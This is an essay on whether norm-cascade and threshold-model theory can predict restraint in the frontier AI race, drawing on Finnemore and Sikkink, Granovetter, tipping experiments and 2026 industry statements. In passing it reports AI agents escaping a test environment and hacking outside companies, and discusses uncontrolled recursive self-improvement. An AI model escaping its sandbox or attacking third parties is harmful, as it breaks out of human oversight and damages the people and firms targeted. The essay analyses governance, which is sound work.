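# Can norm-cascade theory predict whether restraint in the AI race will take hold?

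## The norm life cycle and what restraint in the AI race would mean

Norm-cascade theory, from the study of international relations, explains how new standards of behaviour spread among states. According to the theory, a new standard spreads slowly until a critical mass of states has adopted it, and quickly after that. The question is whether the theory can predict if governments and AI companies will accept limits on racing to build more powerful AI. Events in September 2026 made the question practical. On the 12th, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On the 29th, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police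 yourselves".

### What counts as a norm

The best-known version of the theory comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "doctor", "state" or "liberal state". The word "appropriate" carries a moral judgement. People disapprove of those who break a norm, which separates it from a habit or a technical rule. A norm for AI companies might be that a responsible company does not release an untested model. A company that slows down because it has run out of chips is not following a norm.

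Norms vary in strength, and nobody can observe one directly. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in what actors feel bound to explain. They don't infer norms from behaviour, because they want to know whether norms change behaviour, and that inference would assume the answer. For example, the United States made an effort to explain why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. A government that recognised no norm against the mines would have had nothing to explain. So a norm can exist while powerful actors are breaking it, and their excuses are part of the evidence for it. The method misses norms that are so well established that nobody comments on them.

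### The three stages

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argue that different people, motives and mechanisms drive each stage.

In the emergence stage, people or organisations called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, became convinced after the battle of Solferino in 1859 that armies should treat the wounded and those who care for them as neutral. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which pressed for the first Geneva Convention. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured surgeons were not spoils of war, and that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Finnemore and Sikkink find people like Dunant very hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea, though they add that many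 entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their interests rather than against them. New norms always compete with older ones, so entrepreneurs sometimes deliberately violate accepted standards of behaviour. The suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes because they were disputing those standards.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some, like Dunant, build one for the purpose. Others work inside an organisation with other goals, which affect what they can promote. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because nobody could quantify the benefits well enough to justify the projects as good economics. An AI researcher who campaigns for slower AI while working at an AI company is in much the same position. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that in most cases states must also write the norm into international rules or organisations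 before it can spread widely. Written rules define what counts as a violation and give states a procedure for punishing it. They treat women's suffrage as an exception because it spread before any such rules existed.

In the second stage, the cascade, adoption spreads quickly because states respond to one another as well as to pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this as active socialisation and consider the common metaphor of contagion too passive. States that have adopted the norm praise, shame, reward and sanction those that have not, while international organisations and campaign networks monitor compliance and publicise violations. Once it had its treaty, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers.

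Three motives make governments give way. The first is legitimation. A government with a bad reputation abroad loses trust and credibility, and its own citizens may judge it by what other countries think of it. The second is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs. The third is esteem, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that the evidence on conformity and esteem comes from psychological research on individuals and is hard to apply to states. It is at least as hard to apply to companies, which also answer to shareholders.

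In the last stage, internalisation, actors take the norm for granted and comply almost automatically. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Internalisation happens largely through professional training. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, and ministries fill up with professionals who carry the values of their training into policy. The rest comes from habit, as officials who work together for years on technical tasks come to trust one another and stop asking whether they should. Norms don't always get this far, and many never reach the second stage.

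### The tipping point and the case of women's suffrage

The tipping point lies between emergence and cascade, and is the level of adoption beyond which further adoption sustains itself. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two hypotheses about where it falls, both tentative because, as they concede, no one had worked out how to specify it beforehand. The first is that norms rarely tip before about one-third of the states in the international system have adopted them. This share of states is not necessarily related to the thresholds that experimenters have since found in small laboratory groups.

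The second hypothesis is that some states count for more than others. A state is critical if the lack of its support would compromise the norm's purpose. Support from Britain and France was essential to the first Geneva Convention in Europe. A country that neither made nor used landmines could not have been critical to a ban on them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. Finnemore and Sikkink require only some critical states to join, and they do not say how many can stay out before the norm fails in its purpose.

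Their article is about states and mentions companies only in a note on activists who lobbied polluters such as McDonald's directly. But its argument extends easily to companies in the AI race, because they build nearly all of the most capable systems. A critical actor here is a state or company whose refusal to adopt the norm would defeat its purpose.

Their most detailed example is women's suffrage, for which they use a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. The campaign began at the Seneca Falls Conference in 1848 and gained an international association in 1904. By 1930 twenty states, about a third of those that existed, had given women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The first adopters, New Zealand, Australia and Finland, were not great powers. The United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

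The size of the acceleration depends on the starting year. Measured from 1848, the rate of adoption rose about tenfold, from one state every four years to more than two a year. Measured from 1890, when Western countries began to grant the vote, it rose about fivefold. If twenty states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about sixty states then, yet some sixty-eight had adopted by 1950. Some of the later adopters were therefore almost certainly new states, which had no old rule to overturn.

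The better evidence for a cascade in women's suffrage is a change in what drove adoption, which the theory requires. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without any. A steep adoption curve alone would not show a cascade, because many actors can adopt a norm at once for unrelated reasons.

### Which norms succeed

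Critics had complained that research on norms offered no hypotheses about which norms would matter. Finnemore and Sikkink responded by collecting several hypotheses from the existing literature and offering them for testing. Six of these hypotheses are relevant to restraint in technology.

1. Governments adopt international norms more readily when they need legitimation, either because unrest threatens them at home or because they are unsure of their standing abroad. Amy Gurowitz argued that Japan was more open than Germany to norms about refugees because it was insecure about its role as an international leader.
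2. Norms spread further when prominent states promote them, meaning states that others regard as successful and want to resemble. Almost all the leaders on women's suffrage were Western.
3. Clear and specific norms do better than ambiguous and complex ones. So do norms that have already survived some challenges.
4. Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people travel well, especially when the causal chain from act to injury is short. Sikkink developed this idea with Margaret Keck. It would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, with many of the same organisers, never tipped.
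5. A new norm does better when it fits an established one. The prohibition on chemical weapons drew strength from an older prohibition on poison. Campaigners often have to construct the fit themselves: opponents of "female circumcision" made little headway until they renamed it mutilation and put it under the heading of violence against women.
6. Historical moments matter. A war or a depression discredits the ideas that people blame for it and sends governments looking for new ones.

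These hypotheses come from different scholars and are in tension with one another. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, rejected the idea that the nature of the harm decides whether a norm takes hold, because chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that nobody banned. The hypotheses are also unweighted, so if a norm is clear but the harm it addresses is remote, there is no way to tell which consideration matters more. The sixth is much easier to apply in hindsight. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, lawmakers called recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". It would have been hard to judge in the same month whether those incidents had the effect on AI that a war has on diplomacy.

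### Racing, and four norms that would restrain it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if rivals were not doing the same. Developing AI quickly for other reasons is not racing. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who believes that has a reason to hurry even without competitors.

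Outsiders cannot see how fast a company would go without competitors, but insiders have described the pressure. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each actor does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would gain from joint restraint.

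A restraint norm is one under which actors forgo or delay a capability they could build or use. People who call for restraint in AI have meant at least four different norms, and support for one is poor evidence of support for another.

The mildest form of restraint is testing before release. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, though Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. The framework was confidential, and in September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the president to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). This secrecy matters a good deal under Finnemore and Sikkink's third condition, because people cannot condemn the breach of a standard they have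 never seen. The norm also leaves companies free to use a model internally while they wait to release it, and by June Anthropic's own model was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had earlier proposed a stricter scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research, and other developers, once notified, do the same.

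A second norm is to build the means of slowing down together. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing here means slowing frontier development on purpose, across competing companies and countries together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more narrowly, in terms of when anyone within a jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing means giving companies adequate time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. But a company could fully honour the norm of building tools for pacing and never slow down.

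The third norm would limit automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train better AI systems. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up the making of the next. Fist and Khan, who write on policy for the Institute for Progress, describe companies as racing to bring it about while growing more worried about the consequences of success. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Such limits are hard to define. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from the principle that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but concedes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, it is not obvious whether an engineer who approves a thousand model-written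 changes a day has complied.

The last and most demanding norm is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Its supporters mostly argue that developers are not on course to learn how to control such a system before they build one. Amodei, who favours testing, pacing and speed limits, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A ban sounds like the clearest of the four norms, which should help it on Finnemore and Sikkink's third condition, but the meaning of its key term was already changing. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) gives the official replacement as "Super Intelligence". Under the US government's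 new terminology, a ban on super intelligence would seem to cover every chatbot in use.

### Three tests of whether restraint has taken hold

Endorsement is the easiest test to apply and to pass. Finnemore and Sikkink count adoption by states, but a state that gave women the vote had changed its law, while a company that endorses a slower pace has only issued a statement. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told reporters, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He may have been wrong about the motive, but the call alone could not prove that it was sincere. It also matters which norm an actor has endorsed. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the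 September accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, which resemble the testing norm and have little to do with speed. The timing of endorsements is ambiguous too. Four laboratories that speak up within nine hours may be responding to one another, as in a cascade, or they may all be responding to the same alarming summer, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

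The second test, which comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, is whether actors who break the norm feel bound to justify themselves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is doing what it warns against by racing to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this pulls its rivals along in both races. Amodei grants that being ahead accelerates the field, admits mistakes, and says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. An executive who sensed no expectation of caution would be unlikely to defend himself this way, so his response is some evidence of a norm.

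The content of the excuse also matters. An actor who says "We would slow down if the others did" accepts the norm but blames circumstances for not following it. One who says "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is close to Amodei's wording, appeals to a rival norm under which falling behind is the irresponsible act. An actor who presents acceleration as a virtue, without any excuse, has not accepted the restraint norm at all.

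The third test is whether a critical actor makes a costly change in behaviour, giving up or delaying something valuable that it could have had. This test matters most to anyone worried about the race, but it can mislead in both directions. A company might hold a model back because officials pressed it to, or because the model was not ready, and neither would show that a norm was at work. Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee is a real change, and Amodei presents it as the step that makes any promise to slow down verifiable, but it does not itself slow anything. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, doubted that more would follow, judging that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

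A company can word a promise of restraint so that it never has to slow down. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that a company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to go no faster. The commitment lapses if keeping it would leave the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable, since a careful company that falls behind may leave careless ones in the lead. But it would release every company except the least cautious, whose restraint is most in doubt.

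## How groups tip: threshold models and experiments

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them, but they could not explain why a group tips at one level of adoption rather than another. Sociologists had a model of this by the 1970s, and experimenters have since tipped groups of people in controlled conditions.

### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. His main example is joining a riot, which gets safer as the riot grows because the chance of arrest falls. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before the benefits of acting exceed the drawbacks for him and he joins in. Cautious people have high thresholds, and an instigator, who will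 riot alone, has a threshold of zero.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with the first person because nobody is willing to be the second rioter.

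The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(r) be the proportion of people whose threshold is r or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The outcome therefore depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average can be a poor guide to it. In another of Granovetter's examples, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread, is a little below 12.2, about six people riot. If it is a little above, nearly everyone does. The wider spread puts more people at the low end, where a riot has to start.

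Granovetter concluded that we can't safely infer what individuals want from what their group does. Newspapers would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. By the same reasoning, even if no AI company is slowing down, there could be many that would if one or two others did.

Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city's people are spread evenly across thresholds from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds will have no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0%), and another 14% will have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So roughly half the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that the model is less fragile if people behave a little randomly, plausibly because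 someone who acts before the crowd reaches his threshold can fill a gap in the sequence of thresholds.

### Tipping a group with a committed minority

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw their partner's answer but did not know their partner's identity or the size of the group. Although they earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole group, every group settled on a single name.

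Confederates of the experimenters then began to enter a different name, such as "Mary", and never changed it. Each of the five trials had one group with a committed minority below 25% and one with a minority of 25% or more. In the groups with minorities below 25%, on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% won over everyone. In one trial, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

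Ten groups is a small sample. The largest minority that failed was 21%, the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and none fell in between. The more exact figure of about 24% comes from the accompanying model, in which each player uses the name they met most often in their last M encounters. Centola and colleagues found that with M set to about 12, the model correctly predicted 80% of people's choices.

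A player gains from switching only if more than half of his partners use the new name, but a quarter of the group is enough to tip the rest because some players happen to meet several confederates in a row. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a player who remembers 12 encounters has about a 1 in 70 chance that most of them featured it. When that happens he switches, which makes everybody else more likely to meet mostly the new name too. If the minority is too small, converts meet the old name and switch back before enough others have joined them.

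Players with short memories are more likely to have met the new name, by chance, in most of the encounters they remember. For a player who remembers four encounters, the chance of having met it in at least three is about 1 in 20. In the model, the tipping point is a little over 10% of the group when players remember four encounters and 40% when they remember 100. If institutions resemble the players in this respect, those that give weight to a long history of racing would be harder to tip than new ones.

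Payoffs also move the threshold. If the new name is worth twice as much as the old one, fewer than 10% of the group can tip the rest. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal, and they warn that emotional attachment to established behaviour can create resistance that their design left out. The design also did not test whether people will go first when doing so hurts them, because the confederates were there to lose money.

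### When going first is expensive

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) used no confederates, so any change had to start with the participants. The experimenters divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every period, each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then the experimenters changed a few students' payoffs at a time until all of them earned more from green. The students knew in advance that this would happen.

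Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour. The first people to choose green therefore paid the most. Andreoni and colleagues calculated the tipping threshold as

0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of change ÷ maximum penalty)

For example, if the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30% of the group. A student who believes that switching will make the change happen sooner has a lower threshold, and some students are optimistic enough to go first.

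There were six groups in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
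| Reward for those who switched earliest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Across the first four conditions, the model correctly classified 23 of the 24 groups. In the model, change is nearly certain if the threshold is below 35% and unlikely if it is higher. The result is less impressive because Andreoni and colleagues estimated some of the model's parameters from the same experiment, but the model also did well on groups they had left out of the estimation. It was also right about every group in the naming experiment.

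In the baseline, all six groups stayed with blue, even though everyone would have been better off with green and had been told that preferences were shifting toward it. When students could set the penalties themselves, five of six groups still stayed with blue. These students raised the penalties over time, particularly after a costly mismatch of their own.

The poll was the most successful remedy when the threshold was 43%. It showed students that most of the others wanted to switch, without changing anyone's payoff. Whether a group tips therefore depends on what people expect others to do as well as on payoffs. Faster feedback seems to have discouraged potential leaders by quickly showing them that most people were still choosing blue. Rewards produced more leaders but not enough followers, because people who were slightly less willing to switch still had no reason to. Most leaders would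 have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. The July statement by AI laboratory employees resembles the poll, except that most of its signers don't decide what their companies do.

### How much the threshold varies

Other research confirms that no single percentage applies everywhere. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) found that change typically occurs when about 25% of people take part, with a range of 10% to 43%, and that tipping is not guaranteed if people are resistant. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5% to 40%.

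Whether a group tips can depend as much on group identity as on how many people switch. *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* describes an experiment run around the 2020 US elections. Groups first settled on one of two options, and the experimenters then gave half of each group strong incentives to switch. Groups whose options had neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm. Tipping was much harder in groups whose options carried partisan political images, even though the images had no effect on anyone's payoff. A restraint norm that becomes associated with one party or one country might meet the same resistance, even if many actors have adopted it.

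Outside the laboratory, there may be no tipping point. Researchers measured rates of female genital cutting in 45 communities, expecting that if families were coordinating with one another, nearly all or almost none would practise it in each community. They found no sign of that pattern. A campaign to win over a critical mass of families there would have relied on a mechanism that was not at work.

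The size of the minority needed to tip a group varies most in experiments on AI systems. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), copies of a language model played a version of the naming game with two letters, Q and M. Each group began in full agreement on one letter, and the experimenters added committed copies that always played the other. With Llama 3, a model from Meta, one committed copy in a group of 48 could move the rest from Q to M, but moving them from M to Q took six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed five in a group of 24 in either direction. Llama 2, an older model, needed 16 out of 24, or two-thirds of the group, to abandon M. Groups of Llama 3.1 went from Q to M with no committed copies.

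The letters earned the same reward, and individual copies with no history of play showed no significant preference between them. The preference for M appeared only once the copies interacted, so even a perfect survey of every copy in isolation would not have revealed the threshold.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating published research. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move after a success is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply*, argued that a model following that advice would keep the established letter rather than give it up to a minority. They also found that the models took the game to have one opponent, not a population. The reply is a good answer for the tipping results,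 but neither argument shows that groups of chatbots are a good stand-in for governments, and the original study did not treat them as substitutes for people.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues later tested many pairs of conventions in *Indirect tipping* (2026). In groups made up of copies of one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could replace one convention with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible however large the committed group was. The threshold therefore depends on the existing convention and its proposed replacement, as well as on who is in the group. If this applies to AI companies, knowing the share needed to establish testing before release would help little in estimating the share needed to establish a ban on superintelligence.

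### Payoffs and the three games

The naming game was a coordination game, in which all the players wanted to match their partners and none had a reason to care which name won. Restraint in a race is different because an actor who slows down gives something up. In an assurance game, each actor prefers restraint if enough others are restrained and otherwise prefers to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by racing, however many others are restrained.

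A simple formula shows how the games differ. Let an actor's gain from choosing restraint over racing be

bx − c

where x is the share of actors already restrained. The cost of being restrained when nobody else is restrained is c. The other term, b, measures how much more attractive restraint becomes, compared with racing, as x rises from zero to one. The gain is zero when x = c/b, and this value, x*, is the tipping point if c is less than b. If c is greater than b, there is no tipping point, because x cannot exceed one.

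The table shows the gain from restraint with b = 10 and two different costs.

| Share already restrained | c = 4 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | −12 |
| 20% | −2 | −10 |
| 40% | 0 | −8 |
| 60% | +2 | −6 |
| 80% | +4 | −4 |
| 100% | +6 | −2 |

With c = 4, the actors are in an assurance game that tips when 40% of them are restrained. Above 40%, those still racing do better by joining the restrained. Below it, restrained actors do better by going back to racing, so even an established norm could unravel if enough actors left. With c = 12, an actor gains by racing even if everyone else is restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma if all of them would still prefer universal restraint to universal racing. Persuading 90% of the actors to show restraint would not start a cascade, because each of the 90% would gain 3 by defecting.

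The naming game fits the same formula. On average, the new name earns a player 40x − 20 cents more per round than the old one, so x* is one half. The confederates succeeded with only a quarter of the group because lucky runs of encounters led enough other players to switch. Chance could not tip the group this way with c = 12, because a player who switched by chance would want to switch back however many others had switched.

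Changing the payoffs can help in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 5 for racing reduces the effective cost of restraint from 12 to 7, and the game then tips at 70%. Praise and shame from peers, which Finnemore and Sikkink think drive a cascade, could raise b. If disapproval of racing grows as more actors adopt the norm, b might rise from 10 to 16, and the game would tip at 75% even with c = 12.

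Even if x* exists, tipping can fail because somebody has to move first. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* reports an experiment in which groups chose between an old norm and a new one. Participants earned 100 points for keeping the old norm and 20 for switching alone. If every actor has the same b and c, as in the table, nobody moves until 40% have moved. The first 40% must either be unusually committed or agree to move together.

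Granovetter objected to treating crowds as a two-person prisoner's dilemma because real actors differ. That simplification works only if everyone has the same preferences, and it usually assumes that they all decide at once. When preferences differ, a norm can tip without becoming universal. Suppose c is 4 for 70% of actors and 12 for the other 30%. Once restraint passes 40%, it can spread through the whole first group and remain stable there while the second group keeps racing.

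The formula also assumes that restraint becomes more attractive as others adopt it. In a race the reverse is possible, because the prize could be largest for an actor whose rivals have all stopped. In that case b is negative, and each new adopter makes racing more tempting for the rest. Which situation AI developers are in is an empirical question that counting endorsements won't settle.

### Counting capability instead of heads

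Everyone in the naming game had the same influence. Granovetter considered what happens when friends count twice as much as strangers. If 48 of the 100 people in a crowd are rioting, a man with a threshold of 50% who gives everyone equal weight stays out. But if 20 people in the crowd are his friends, 15 of them are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in.

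In an AI race, it is natural to weight companies by capability, because a company has more to fear from one rival at the frontier than from several far behind it. Suppose two of ten companies each have 40% of the total capability and the other eight have 2.5% each. Let x now be the share of capability held by restrained companies, and keep b = 10 and c = 4. If all eight small companies adopt restraint, 80% of companies are restrained but x is only 20%. The gain from restraint is −2, so the large companies keep racing and the small ones have reason to resume. If one large company and one small company adopt restraint instead, only 20% of companies are restrained, but x is 42.5%, which is past the tipping point of 40%.

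This defines a critical actor more exactly as one whose share of capability is greater than 1 − x*, because restraint cannot reach x* without that actor. With c = 4, x* is 40%, so only an actor with more than 60% of capability could block restraint alone. When restraint requires more sacrifice, c is higher and more actors can block it. If c rises to 8, x* is 80% and either of the large companies can do so.

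A leader may also have a higher c than a company that is behind, because it has a lead to lose. The companies easiest to persuade may then be the ones whose restraint matters least to the others. *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (Mittal, González-Novo López and Vasconcelos, 2025) reports a related trade-off in a model of people with different preferences and different contacts. The choice of whom to pay to change first affected both how many of those people slipped back and how far the change spread to everyone else, and improving one tended to worsen the other.

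## Why cascades are easier to explain than to predict

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote in 1998 that scholars had good evidence that norms tip but no account of why they do, and no "criteria for specifying a priori where, when, and how we would expect it". Threshold models explain why norms tip, but forecasters can use them to predict tipping only if they already know the thresholds. Experimenters roughly know them when they set the payoffs themselves, but nobody has a list of thresholds for governments or AI companies. Forecasters therefore have to rely on the conditions that seem to help norms succeed, and there are several reasons to distrust those conditions as a guide.

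### The missing failures

Finnemore and Sikkink generalised from published research, and scholars tend to study well-known norms. Their two main examples, women's suffrage and the laws of war, both succeeded. They noted that many norms never tip, and Finnemore later wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) that failure may even be the usual outcome. Researchers can identify what successful norms have in common by studying successes, but they need to compare them with failures to learn whether those features made any difference.

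Suppose that 60 campaigns promote new norms, 12 succeed, and prominent states backed 10 of those 12. To judge whether such backing matters, we also need to know how many of the 48 failed campaigns had it.

| Failed campaigns with backing | Success rate with backing | Success rate without backing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 48 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 of 48 | 56% | 5% |

Backing does not predict success in the first row but strongly predicts it in the second. A researcher who studied only the 12 successes could not tell which row was accurate.

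Some failures are hard to count because no campaign ever began. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011) observed that campaigners had secured bans on several weapons since the early 1990s while ignoring at least as many comparable ones. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had norms against them, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which did not. She argues that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes the rest of a network will take up. A persistent norm entrepreneur can still fail because those organisations are not interested.

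Whether a norm has failed depends on the date at which it is judged, as autonomous weapons show. Carpenter recounted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that academics had been raising the issue since 2004, and that in 2009 a campaigner at a mainstream disarmament organisation told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Then the president of the Red Cross acknowledged the ethical problem in 2011, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012. Within a month, nine organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. By 2013, one of the two neglected causes in Carpenter's 2011 comparison had become prominent. A test that doesn't fix the date in advance can therefore count the same norm as a failure or a success.

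The merits of a cause are also not enough to predict whether campaigners will take it up. For *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, Carpenter (2007) ran focus groups with humanitarian workers about the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape. Human rights campaigners had given the subject little attention, even though the children were clearly innocent. Her analysis suggested that relations between networks working on different issues mattered more than what happened within any one network.

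The temperance campaign allows a closer comparison because many of its organisers also worked for women's suffrage or against slavery. They brought much the same skill and connections to each cause, so the content of the norm is a more plausible reason for the different results. But temperance also required drinkers to give up something they enjoyed, whereas votes for women made little noticeable difference to most men's daily lives. Restraint in the AI race is more like temperance in this respect.

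Studying only successful norms weakens claims about which norms will spread more than claims about how they spread. For example, countries began giving women the vote without domestic pressure after 1930, and failed campaigns elsewhere would not change that. But forecasting requires claims about which norms will spread. Carpenter's work suggests that researchers can develop these by choosing cases according to the problem they address, and only then finding out what happened to them.

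### Hidden preferences

Even with a complete record of failed cascades, a forecaster would struggle to tell whether a particular group was close to tipping. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government hide this as long as the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. The paper appeared in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell.

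In Kuran's model each person sides publicly with the government or the opposition, and cares about two things. One is the reward for belonging to a camp, which grows with the size of the camp. The other is the discomfort of saying what one doesn't believe. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of society that he expects to support the opposition. He joins the opposition when

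F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and N is the value of being honest. His own effect on the outcome is too small to matter to him, so it does not appear.

A simplified version shows why this makes cascades hard to predict. In it, the reward for joining either camp equals that camp's share of support, and complete honesty is worth 0.5. Someone wholly opposed to the government joins the opposition once he expects more than 25% of people to support the opposition. Someone wholly content with the government joins only if he expects more than 75%. Suppose everybody in one country privately hates the government and everybody in another likes it. If nobody expects any opposition, both countries are silent. If a rumour or a strike persuades people that 30% are about to join the opposition, everyone in the first country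 joins and nobody in the second does. Beforehand, an observer who had seen only public behaviour would have had no reason to predict different outcomes for the two countries.

Kuran's historical evidence is that people with every reason to predict revolutions correctly got them wrong. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and he fell 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Lenin, then in exile in Switzerland, predicted at the start of 1917 that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks.

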